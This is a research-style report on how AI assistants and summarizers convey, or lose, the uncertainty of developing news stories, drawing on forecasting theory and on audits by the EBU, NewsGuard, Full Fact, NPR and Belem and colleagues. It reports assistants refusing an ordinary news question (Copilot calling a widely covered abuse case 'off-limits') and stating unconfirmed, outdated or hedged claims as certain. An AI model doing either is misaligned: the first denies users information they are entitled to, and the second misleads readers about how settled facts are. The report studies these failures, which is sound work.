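# Do language models convey how uncertain breaking news is?

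## What it means for a news summary to convey uncertainty

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs that learn to write from large amounts of text. People use these assistants to follow the news, and the assistants usually answer by finding a few articles and summarizing them. Much of that news is still unsettled when the user asks. For example, officials may be revising a death toll, police may not have confirmed a suspect's name, or a parliament may not vote until next week. A summary should leave the reader about as sure of each claim as the evidence allows. A summary that gets every fact right can still fail to do this if it sounds too sure or not sure enough.

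What counts as "the evidence" for a news summary can be unclear. In an invented example, two governments are negotiating a ceasefire, and a newspaper runs the headline "Deal close". The article quotes a mediator who calls the talks nearly finished, but it also reports that one delegation disputes the timetable for withdrawing troops and that nobody has agreed who will monitor the border. Traders on a prediction market (an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens) put the chance of a signed deal by the end of the month at 50%. A user asks an assistant for the latest news, and it writes, "The two governments are about to sign a ceasefire."

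There are four separate quantities in this example:

- The tone of the headline. "Deal close" is optimistic, and a reader who stops there would probably guess that a signing is likely.
- The expressed certainty of the article, meaning how sure the text sounds about a claim, whatever the truth of the claim. On the signing, the article sounds quite unsure.
- The expressed certainty of the summary. "About to sign" is close to a flat prediction. The assistant has followed the headline and dropped the disputes.
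- The probability that the governments sign. Nobody can observe this directly, and the market's 50% is an estimate of it.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models rewrite scientific findings and radiology reports, distinguishes expressed certainty from factuality (whether a claim is true). It contrasts a sentence saying there is evidence to suggest that X may cause Y with one concluding that X causes Y. The second sentence covers the same topic but drops the hedges, the words or phrases that mark a claim as less than certain. If the two governments do sign the next morning, the assistant's sentence will have come true, but it will still have expressed more certainty than the article it summarized. Conversely, a summary might reproduce the article's doubts exactly and leave readers more pessimistic than the traders, who may know things the reporter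 did not. Expressed certainty can also differ between claims in the same text. The article expresses doubt about the signing but states confidently that talks are taking place.

The implied probability, which is the probability a reader would give the event after reading the text, is what ultimately matters to the reader. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) builds on this idea by defining a model's long answers as well calibrated in their language if they enable a reader to make well-calibrated forecasts (calibration is defined precisely below). Converting words to a number takes some care because people differ considerably in how they read words like "likely", as *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* notes.

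This raises the questions of which of the four quantities an assistant's wording actually tracks and which it should track.

### What has happened and what will happen

Suppose the same article also reports that shelling killed at least 40 people in a border town the night before, by one ministry's count. The reader is uncertain about this figure too, but in a different way. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) separates uncertainty about future events, which we "can't know" for certain, from uncertainty about past or present facts, such as who committed a particular crime, which we "don't know" but could in principle establish. The two kinds overlap, because a forecast usually involves some ignorance about the present. For example, whether the governments sign next week depends partly on instructions the delegations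 already have.

Probabilities can express uncertainty about facts that are already settled as well as about future events. If someone flips a coin and covers it before looking, the right probability for heads is still ½, even though the coin has landed. Van der Bles and colleagues also cite Barack Obama's account of the intelligence on Osama bin Laden's whereabouts. Some officers thought there was a 30% or 40% chance that he was in the compound, others went as high as 80% or 90%, and Obama told them it was basically 50–50, although bin Laden was already either there or not.

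Prediction markets, though, mostly deal with future events, as do forecasting tournaments, in which people or models submit probabilities and earn scores without trading. One practical reason is that every question needs a resolution, a decision under written rules on whether the event happened, and disputed facts make that hard. Metaculus, a large online forecasting platform, asks about future events, and when reports conflict over what happened, its administrators can resolve the question as "Ambiguous", in which case nobody gets a score. A market could list a contract on the death toll, but its rules would have to specify a source, such as the ministry's figure on Friday. Traders would then be pricing the figure the ministry will publish, which may differ from the number of people who died.

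A forecast aggregate is one probability that combines many forecasters' judgments, such as a market price or a pooled tournament forecast. It can guide only part of a news summary. It can help an assistant word the sentence about the ceasefire, but for the sentence about the shelling, the assistant has little more than the sources and their hedges ("at least", "by one ministry's count").

Losing hedges of this sort can do serious damage. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The Butler Review, an independent inquiry set up in 2004, found no deliberate distortion in it, but the dossier had left out or not made clear enough the uncertainty expressed in the original, non-public intelligence assessments. After the invasion, inspectors found no active weapons of mass destruction. Van der Bles and colleagues describe this as a failure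 to communicate uncertainty.

They also distinguish direct from indirect uncertainty. Direct uncertainty is about the fact itself, as when a summary says that between 30 and 50 people died. Indirect uncertainty is about the quality of the evidence, as when the toll comes from a ministry that is a party to the conflict and has let no reporters into the town. A probability expresses only the direct kind. A market price of 50% might come from traders who have studied the talks closely and found the arguments balanced, or from traders who know almost nothing. Unlike a price, a well-written summary can convey both kinds of uncertainty.

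### Reading a price as a probability

The standard contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If the ceasefire contract trades at 50 cents, a trader who believes the chance of a deal is 60% expects to get back an average of 60 cents for each 50 cents spent, so has a reason to buy. A trader who believes the chance is 40% has a reason to sell, or to buy the opposite contract, which pays $1 if there is no deal. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two balance. This is why a price of X cents is usually taken to imply a probability of X%, a convention that Levy (2025) states as a rule in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*.

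Polymarket, one of the best-known prediction markets, gives its users the same rule, but the percentage on its site is not necessarily a price at which anyone can trade. If the highest offer to buy is 34 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 40 cents, the site displays the midpoint, 37%. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, it displays the price of the last trade, which may be out of date.

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) asked whether the convention, which some researchers had taken for granted, has any theoretical basis. He considered traders who care only about their expected winnings and therefore stake everything they have whenever the price differs from their belief. In that case, the price need not equal the traders' mean belief. At 50 cents, buyers and sellers risk the same amount per contract, so the market balances when half the traders think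 the event is more than 50% likely and half think it is less. The median belief is then 50%, but the mean could lie anywhere between 25% and 75%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model of more cautious traders. If each trader has logarithmic utility (roughly, an extra dollar matters less the richer you are), the number of contracts a trader wants is

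$$x = y\,\frac{q-\pi}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

where $y$ is the trader's wealth, $q$ the trader's belief and $\pi$ the price. Purchases and sales have to cancel out across the market. If wealth and beliefs are unrelated, this happens exactly when $\pi$ equals the average of all the $q$'s. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the price is a wealth-weighted average, which might be an improvement if accurate traders tend to get rich. With other attitudes to risk the price drifts from the mean, but generally not far. The gap is very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents, and larger near the extremes or when traders disagree widely.

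So a 50-cent price is about the easiest case for the convention, and a 3-cent price is harder. The reply doesn't fully answer Manski's point. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) still describes the step from prices to probabilities as resting on assumptions about traders that may not hold in practice. The theory also connects prices only to what traders believe. Whether those beliefs are accurate is an empirical question, and real prices do have some biases.

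News organizations already use numbers from prediction markets. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates these markets in the United States. Its proposed rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), lists news media among those who treat prediction markets as a source of reliable information. It reports that trading on CFTC-registered exchanges exceeded $25 billion in 2025.

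### Pooling forecasts without trading

A tournament gets to a single probability by a shorter route. Forecasters type in a probability, and the organizers combine the answers. As Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains, its forecasters buy no shares and stake no money; they compete for prizes and for places on a leaderboard. The platform's headline number is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If five people forecast the ceasefire on the same day at 30%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 90%, the median is 50%, and it would stay there if the most optimistic of them moved to 99%. (On a market, a rich optimist could push the price up by buying.)

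Other organizers combine forecasts in more elaborate ways. In the two-season tournament that *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* analyses, the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records, then adjusted the combined figure to correct for systematic over- or underconfidence.

### Calibration and the Brier score

If the month ends and the governments have not signed, that alone does not make the market's 50% wrong. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, begin from the view that a probability expresses a degree of belief, so there is no "correct" probability in the world to compare it with. A single false claim does not invalidate the probability of 0.7 that someone gave it, but if they give 0.7 to 10,000 independent claims and only 25 are true, something is clearly wrong.

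Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, is missing in that case. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A forecaster is overconfident if only 70% of the claims given an 80% chance turn out true, and underconfident if 95% do. Calibration applies to facts as well as forecasts. Lichtenstein and colleagues illustrate it with questions such as whether absinthe is a precious stone, so in principle one could check an assistant's calibration on death tolls once the true figures are known.

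Measuring calibration requires many cases, but the Brier score can be computed for a single one. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower average across questions is better. For example, a reader of "about to sign" might come away with a probability of 0.9, while another reader might use the market's 0.5.

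| Probability | Score if no deal | Score if deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no deal, the confident reader does much worse, scoring 0.81 against 0.25. If the governments had signed, the confident reader would have done much better, even if 50% was the best forecast anyone could have made beforehand. Levy makes the same point about a die: a forecast of 1/6 for a six is correct, but a single roll may still favour a forecaster who was certain of one. The better forecast wins on average. If events of this kind really happen half the time, a forecast of 0.9 has an average score of (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. In general, when the true frequency is $p$ and the forecast is $f$, the expected score is $p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$. The forecaster controls only the second term, which is smallest when $f = p$, so forecasters do best by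 reporting what they believe.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score because he wanted that property. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he set out to check weather forecasts in a way that would not tempt forecasters to play the system. He remarked that anyone who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". His version adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, and for yes-or-no events it is twice the score used here.

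His worked example also shows why calibration is not enough. The forecaster made ten forecasts, it rained on three of the ten occasions, and he scored 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.21, more than twice as bad, because that forecast never separates the wet days from the dry ones. Similarly, if an assistant wrote "this could go either way" about every negotiation in the news and half of them succeeded, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its users could not tell which negotiations were more likely to succeed.

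## How assistants answered questions about developing stories

### Apple's notification summaries

In December 2024 Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its AI software for phones, in the UK. One feature condensed a user's missed alerts into a single short message. Within days the BBC complained to Apple that the feature had produced a false headline about Luigi Mangione, who had been arrested after the murder of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, and had made it look as though BBC News had published the claim.

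On a Thursday night in January, the BBC News app sent out an alert that Luke Littler had won his semi-final at the PDC World Championship, a darts tournament. The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* describes how some users received the feature's summary on Friday, before the final, and read "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship". The other items in the same summary, about South Korea and flu, were accurate. Another summary that day correctly listed Littler and Michael van Gerwen as the finalists, but included a claim that the "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal" had come out as gay. The original story seems to have been about a different player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva.

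The Nadal alert mistook one person for another. The Littler alert is closer to the problem of lost uncertainty, because it reported an undecided result as settled. Littler did win that evening, but nothing in the BBC's story justified the alert. Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors* recounts a similar error, in which a summary of *New York Times* alerts reported that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested. The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for him, but nobody had arrested him.

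Apple first promised an update that would make clear when software had written a summary. Later in January it suspended the summaries for news and said that improvements would come in a future update, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. The next iPhone operating system, iOS 18.3, switched them off for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining summaries in italics. iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment* quotes the warning it also gave users: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines".

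### The broadcasters' study

Apple had not disclosed how many users reported errors, so these cases give no error rate. A much larger study later in 2025, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, measured an error rate for assistants that answer questions. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC, and 22 broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages.

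The organizers chose 30 core questions from what audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, with an instruction to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. They judged each answer by the facts as of the day it was given, so later developments did not count against it. An accuracy issue was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader.

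The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. Some answers cited pages that did not contain the claim, and others had no links at all. Inaccuracy came next at 20%, then missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30–37% for the other assistants, mostly because of its sourcing. All four assistants had significant accuracy issues in between 18% and 22% of their answers.

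The 20% is therefore more informative than the 45% about whether a reader comes away with the right beliefs. Composite figures depend heavily on what they include. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, an audit of four chatbots, reports a 90% chance of a flawed answer about the US midterm elections, but it counts a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet as a flaw, as well as a factual error.

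The assistants had shown signs of improvement since a smaller BBC study in December 2024. Among the answers BBC journalists rated, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in six months. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on that measure.

### Old figures in new answers

Answers to "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" did worst when every kind of issue was counted. Excluding sourcing issues, 47% of them had a significant issue, compared with 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 9% for a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup.

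The broadcasters asked about the earthquake two months after it struck in late March, so the difficulty came from old articles still online rather than from events still unfolding. Officials revise a death toll many times, and each figure stays on the web in an article that was correct on the day it appeared. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, observed that assistants often combine information from articles published at different times. Such an answer can cite real articles throughout and still give a toll that was not correct on any day.

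One figure still in circulation was a forecast of the death toll that the United States Geological Survey (USGS) had published just after the earthquake. Several assistants repeated its range of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. Perplexity added that "these figures have not been officially confirmed", which is misleading because it suggests that somebody had counted the deaths and was waiting for official confirmation. Gemini wrote that the USGS had initially estimated that the toll "could exceed 10,000". The Spanish broadcaster RTVE pointed out that this omitted the 35% probability the USGS model had given for a toll between 10,000 and 100,000. Gemini had replaced that probability with "could", even though news sources rarely state their uncertainty as a number.

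Other answers were simply out of date. Three assistants named Francis as pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. Asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 vote and left out the one held a month before the question was asked. Another Copilot answer said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. None of these answers mentioned that the information might be old. Readers who see "is under way" have no reason to suspect a source nearly 20 years old, so they will probably assume the trial is current, though there is almost no evidence that it is.

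### Answering when the facts are missing

The assistants refused to answer 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), counting both the core questions and the extra ones that some broadcasters added. In the BBC's first study, the rate was 3%. The EBU interprets the drop as a sign that assistants had become more willing to answer, whether or not they could answer well. Much of the drop came from Gemini, though, which accounted for 12 of the 13 refusals in the first study. The BBC's second round had a single refusal, from Copilot.

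An assistant may refuse to discuss a story for reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence. Copilot told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that the Frosta case, in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients, was "off-limits". It was one of the biggest stories in Norway, and NRK had covered it at length. NRK suspected that the subject of abuse had triggered a safety filter. The user did not learn which parts of the case were established and which were still allegations.

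The raters wanted answers that said what was not known. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini, like the other assistants, could not give "a simple and accurate 'we don't know'" and tried to fill the gap with explanation, whereas a good journalist would explain the limits of what is known. Georgia's public broadcaster said that some answers from ChatGPT and Gemini read like polished news articles, which hid their weak sourcing. The EBU cites OpenAI researchers who suggested that models guess because their training rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

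Some answers wrongly treated missing evidence as evidence against a claim. When the Georgian broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the site, he had not. ChatGPT made a similar but subtler error about extreme weather. It stated that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 "analyzed" events in 2024, which is about 11%. The source had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. ChatGPT had in effect counted the 190 uninvestigated disasters as ones that climate change had not intensified.

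Answers also cast doubt on well-established facts. When Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they had not been, and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had gone up for eight days and stayed for just over nine months after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini gave the Portuguese broadcaster RTP a similar reply, calling the idea "a misconception" and explaining that no astronauts were currently stranded, although the question was about the past. In May 2025, six months after Donald Trump's re-election, Gemini and ChatGPT each gave an answer that treated it as something that might happen. Assistants therefore do not always overstate what is known, and a general instruction to sound less sure would have made some of these answers worse.

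### What the ratings leave open

The journalists recorded whether each answer was wrong but had no scale for rating how confident it sounded, so these results can't be used to calculate a calibration score. The EBU based its findings on over-confidence on the raters' comments, a set of examples and the number of refusals. This evidence shows that assistants were sometimes confidently wrong, but not how often their confident statements were wrong.

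The raters also worked for organizations that compete with the products they were judging. In its foreword, the EBU says AI answers may be drawing readers away from publishers and calls on regulators to act, and CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, was among the Canadian media companies suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names stops a journalist from favouring one over another, but it doesn't correct for a dislike of all four. Project teams checked that each significant issue had clear evidence, and many of the examples are errors that anyone could verify. Even so, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters, and the EBU thinks some of that variation is probably because they applied the scale differently. Nobody rated the broadcasters' own articles in the same way, so there is no human error rate for comparison.

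The study's design probably made the results look better than they would have been for breaking news. The organizers had to fix the questions well ahead, so few of the stories were still changing quickly when the assistants answered. They also left out Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, because these often failed to appear for current news questions. But the results may look worse than those of paid or newer products, because the study covered only free products, in versions that are now old. Gemini was running 2.5 Flash, and ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already replaced as its default model by the time the EBU published in October 2025.

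### More answers, and more false ones

NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites, tests the leading chatbots with false claims circulating in the news and records whether each reply repeats the claim, debunks it or gives no answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that between August 2024 and August 2025 the share of non-responses fell from 31% to 0%, while the share of replies repeating the falsehood rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes both changes to the introduction of web search. Chatbots had previously declined to answer by citing the date their training data ended, but once they could search, they answered from whatever pages they found.

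Debunks, which make up the remaining responses, also rose, from 51% to 65%, so the doubling looks less dramatic when they are included. The table adds the month before the second audit, from NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column excludes non-responses.

| Audit | Repeated the claim | No answer | Debunked it | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
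| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The July 2025 results suggest that chatbots had become slightly more reliable when they did answer, but the August results suggest they had become clearly less reliable. Products don't change that much in a month, so the results probably differ because some batches of claims are harder than others. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) used just ten claims for its January 2026 audit, in which 11 chatbots repeated falsehoods a little over 28% of the time. These numbers are good evidence of the disappearance of refusals, but not of a lasting rise in errors.

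NewsGuard's explanation of why chatbots make errors on new stories is more persuasive than the trend it reports. According to NewsGuard, a model's output usually reflects what is most widespread online rather than what is most accurate, and in the first days of a story the correction may be a single notice on a company's website. In June 2025, for example, a rumour spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The freight airline Cargolux denied that any of its flights had entered Iranian airspace, but by then the *Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au had carried the story, and it filled the search results. Chatbots can also repeat outright fabrications. Euronews (2025) reported that six chatbots repeated as fact a false claim that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep", and that several gave links to a Russian network of false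 news sites.

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that NewsGuard tests each claim in the month it is spreading because chatbots begin to cite corrections as they accumulate. The audits therefore describe how chatbots handle a story early on. Because every claim in the audits is false, they don't measure whether chatbots wrongly deny true reports. A chatbot that denied everything, including the astronauts' nine months in orbit, would get a perfect score.

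### The tests of summer 2026

In August 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published results from a trial of how AI assistants answer questions about false claims. Starting in February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini just before their article came out, then again afterwards. In five months they logged 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after, and many of these entries cover more than one model. Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

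Most of the errors were about pictures and video, so the trial tested identifying footage more than summarizing reports. Some wrong answers were specific enough to suggest that somebody had checked them. In one case, people were passing off a clip of a fire in Glasgow as a missile strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT replied that the clip matched footage of a residential building on Corkidi Street, first posted by the Israeli outlet N12 on 26 October 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the reverse mistake, calling real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated.

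Publishing a correction often helped. Every model that had treated a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as real changed its answer once the fact check was online. But two Gemini models kept describing an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor of New York.

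OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used a developer channel, which differs from the apps people use. OpenAI also said the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image files, and Google said the Gemini models were out of date. These are reasonable complaints about how well the trial represents ordinary use. Google also reported that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retried them. But Full Fact's articles were online by then, so the retest doesn't show what a user would have read on the first day.

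A second Full Fact project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, comes closer to measuring expressed certainty. Staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them. One criterion was transparency, which included communicating uncertainty. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic topics. The recurring faults were presenting old information as current and stating rules from one part of the UK as though they applied everywhere. In both cases, the models left out a qualification the answer needed, such as "as of last year" or "in England".

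The most favourable recent result for chatbots comes from *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American public radio network NPR. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. They also entered the questions into four search engines and collected the ordinary links, along with the AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo showed above them.

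The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All of them rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The AI summaries debunked a smaller share, though still a majority. NPR also compared how often each kind of tool failed to challenge a story at all, counting a page of links as a failure if every relevant result repeated the falsehood uncritically. AI summaries failed most often, followed by pages of links and then chatbots.

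The gap matters because people who use a search engine get the summary without having chosen to consult an AI. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. However, Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the 30 questions and Google for all but three, so Bing's result depends on only a few answers, and the two were judged on different sets of questions. Google called the questions rare and disputed the method, saying that many "failed" responses had offered useful context and links. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries that Bing had got wrong, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, a small return to the refusals that had disappeared from chatbots.

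NPR also found examples of chatbots conveying uncertainty well. When asked how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition for the president's resignation, ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, with no audited data to support them. This answer expressed indirect uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the quality of the evidence.

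Meta AI did worse with a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. It attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and described the supposed report. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but doubted that they excuse the paragraphs before them.

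NPR classed mixed answers as "muddled" and did not count them as debunks. An answer to a neutral question counted as a debunk only if it began with a direct and accurate yes or no. That is fair for stories that NewsGuard had already shown to be false. But on the first day of a real event, an assistant would be marked down under the same rule for opening with "nobody has confirmed this yet", even if that were true.

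## How rewriting makes tentative claims sound certain

Belem and colleagues built a scale for how sure a statement sounds, which the journalists in the broadcasters' study did not have. They used it to study rewritten scientific findings and radiology reports. One source sentence, from a chest X-ray report, was "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). A language model paraphrased the sentence, then repeatedly paraphrased its own output. The topic stayed the same, but the wording went from "could be" to "may be present" to "are present", which presents the possibility as a fact.

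### Comparing two texts at a time

This is an example of certainty distortion, a change in expressed certainty when someone rewrites or summarizes a text. If $c(x)$ is the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change between a source $x_o$ and a model's version $x_M$ is

$$\delta = c(x_M) - c(x_o)$$

A positive $\delta$ means inflation and a negative one means deflation. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites in which $\delta$ is not zero, so a small shift counts as much as a large one.

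$c(x)$ is hard to estimate. Earlier classifiers scored each text separately and could barely tell confident sentences apart. One gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" that the liver matters in a disease, and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore had a model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts. They labelled the texts A and B without saying which was the original, and the model chose from five options, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". Model judges can favour whichever text comes first or second, so the researchers asked again with the order reversed. If both answers favoured the same text but to different degrees, the researchers kept the weaker answer. If the answers contradicted each other, the researchers counted the pair as unchanged.

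To check the judge, 129 people each compared 20 pairs of sentences, drawn from a set of 240, for which sounded more certain. They agreed only weakly with one another, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge's correlation with the annotators' average view was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator, so it is at least as good as one person at this task. Because people often disagree, the averages over hundreds of rewrites are more trustworthy than any single verdict.

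The judge also flags some changes that aren't there. When the researchers tested an early version on 100 pairs they had constructed to be equally certain, it reported a shift in 13 of them. It correctly identified 99 of 100 weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones.

### How often certainty changed

Five models rewrote 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from X-ray reports. They paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings as a *New York Times* journalist might, and the X-ray sentences in plain language for patients. The first four columns of figures show the distortion rate for each task, and the last two show the number of inflated rewrites for every deflated one.

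| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, newspaper style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language | Inflation ratio, science | Inflation ratio, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
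| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

When rewriting in newspaper style, the models changed the certainty of between 44% and 75% of the findings. Most of these changes were slight. If only "clearly" more or less certain rewrites count, the range falls to between 4% and 16%. With an older classifier in place of GPT-5.4 mini, it is between 29% and 42%. The rate of change therefore depends heavily on how it is measured, but the tendency to raise certainty is more consistent. Under the stricter count, four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it, and with the older classifier all five did.

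Human journalists also change the certainty of what they report. When the judge compared the same scientific findings with their actual news coverage, it found distortion in 24% of cases. This was not a controlled comparison, because the journalists may have had other information and nobody had asked them to restate a single sentence. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) offers a closer comparison, between summaries of the same medical articles by older models and by experts. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalization, such as a present-tense statement about patients in general based on a result about a trial's patients. Overgeneralizing is a different fault from sounding too sure, but both drop a qualification that the source included.

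The averages in the table understate how often models make tentative claims sound more certain, because many of the source sentences were already confident. The four models other than GPT-5.4 nano each made 50% to 75% of the least certain quarter of scientific findings sound more certain. Some asymmetry is inevitable, because a heavily hedged sentence has more room to become surer than less sure. But the same models made only 20% to 50% of the most certain quarter sound less certain, even though those sentences had more room to change in that direction. The results for the least certain findings are more relevant to news that is still unsettled.

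The problem persisted in larger models. When writing in newspaper style, Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 56% of the findings, Gemini 3.5 Flash 70% and GPT-5.4 46%. Some of this distortion was understatement rather than exaggeration. GPT-5.4 deflated 31% of the findings and inflated only 15%. The experiments ran between March and May 2026, so they do not cover later models.

Belem and colleagues also tested longer texts, which are closer to what a news assistant handles. Models paraphrased 500 academic abstracts and summarized each in a sentence. The judge then compared the claims that appeared in both the original and the rewrite. Between 15% and 25% of those claims changed in certainty, a lower rate than for single sentences, but inflation was 3 to 11 times as common as deflation. The researchers had not checked this version of the judge against human annotators, and they treat the result as initial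 evidence.

### Rewriting the rewrite

Breaking news is often rewritten several times. A reporter's copy may become an agency story, then a website's article, then an assistant's summary. Belem and colleagues tested whether distortion accumulates over repeated rewrites by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and comparing each result with the original.

With scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came in the first paraphrase. With X-ray sentences, certainty kept rising over repeated paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share it made less certain stayed roughly flat. Belem and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because the X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific ones, which left more to weaken in each pass. They are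 not sure, since the two kinds of text differ in many other ways.

Other work on clinical records suggests that the one-step rates for medical text may understate the problem. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tracked 9,184 diagnoses and findings through summaries for clinicians and rewrites for patients. Each included a phrase such as "likely", "cannot exclude" or "no evidence of", which the researchers had sorted into five levels of certainty. With an ordinary prompt, models kept the original level less than half the time and turned roughly two in five items into definite statements. Models changed the level of certainty more often in this study partly because the researchers tracked only statements with such phrases and favoured documents with many kinds of them. Their software for finding the phrases was 82% accurate in a sample checked by two of the researchers.

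### Asking the model to keep the doubt

To reduce distortion of certainty, Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one after another, to their prompts for the scientific findings: keep the meaning, do not hallucinate, and "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". Averaged over the models, distortion fell from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for newspaper style.

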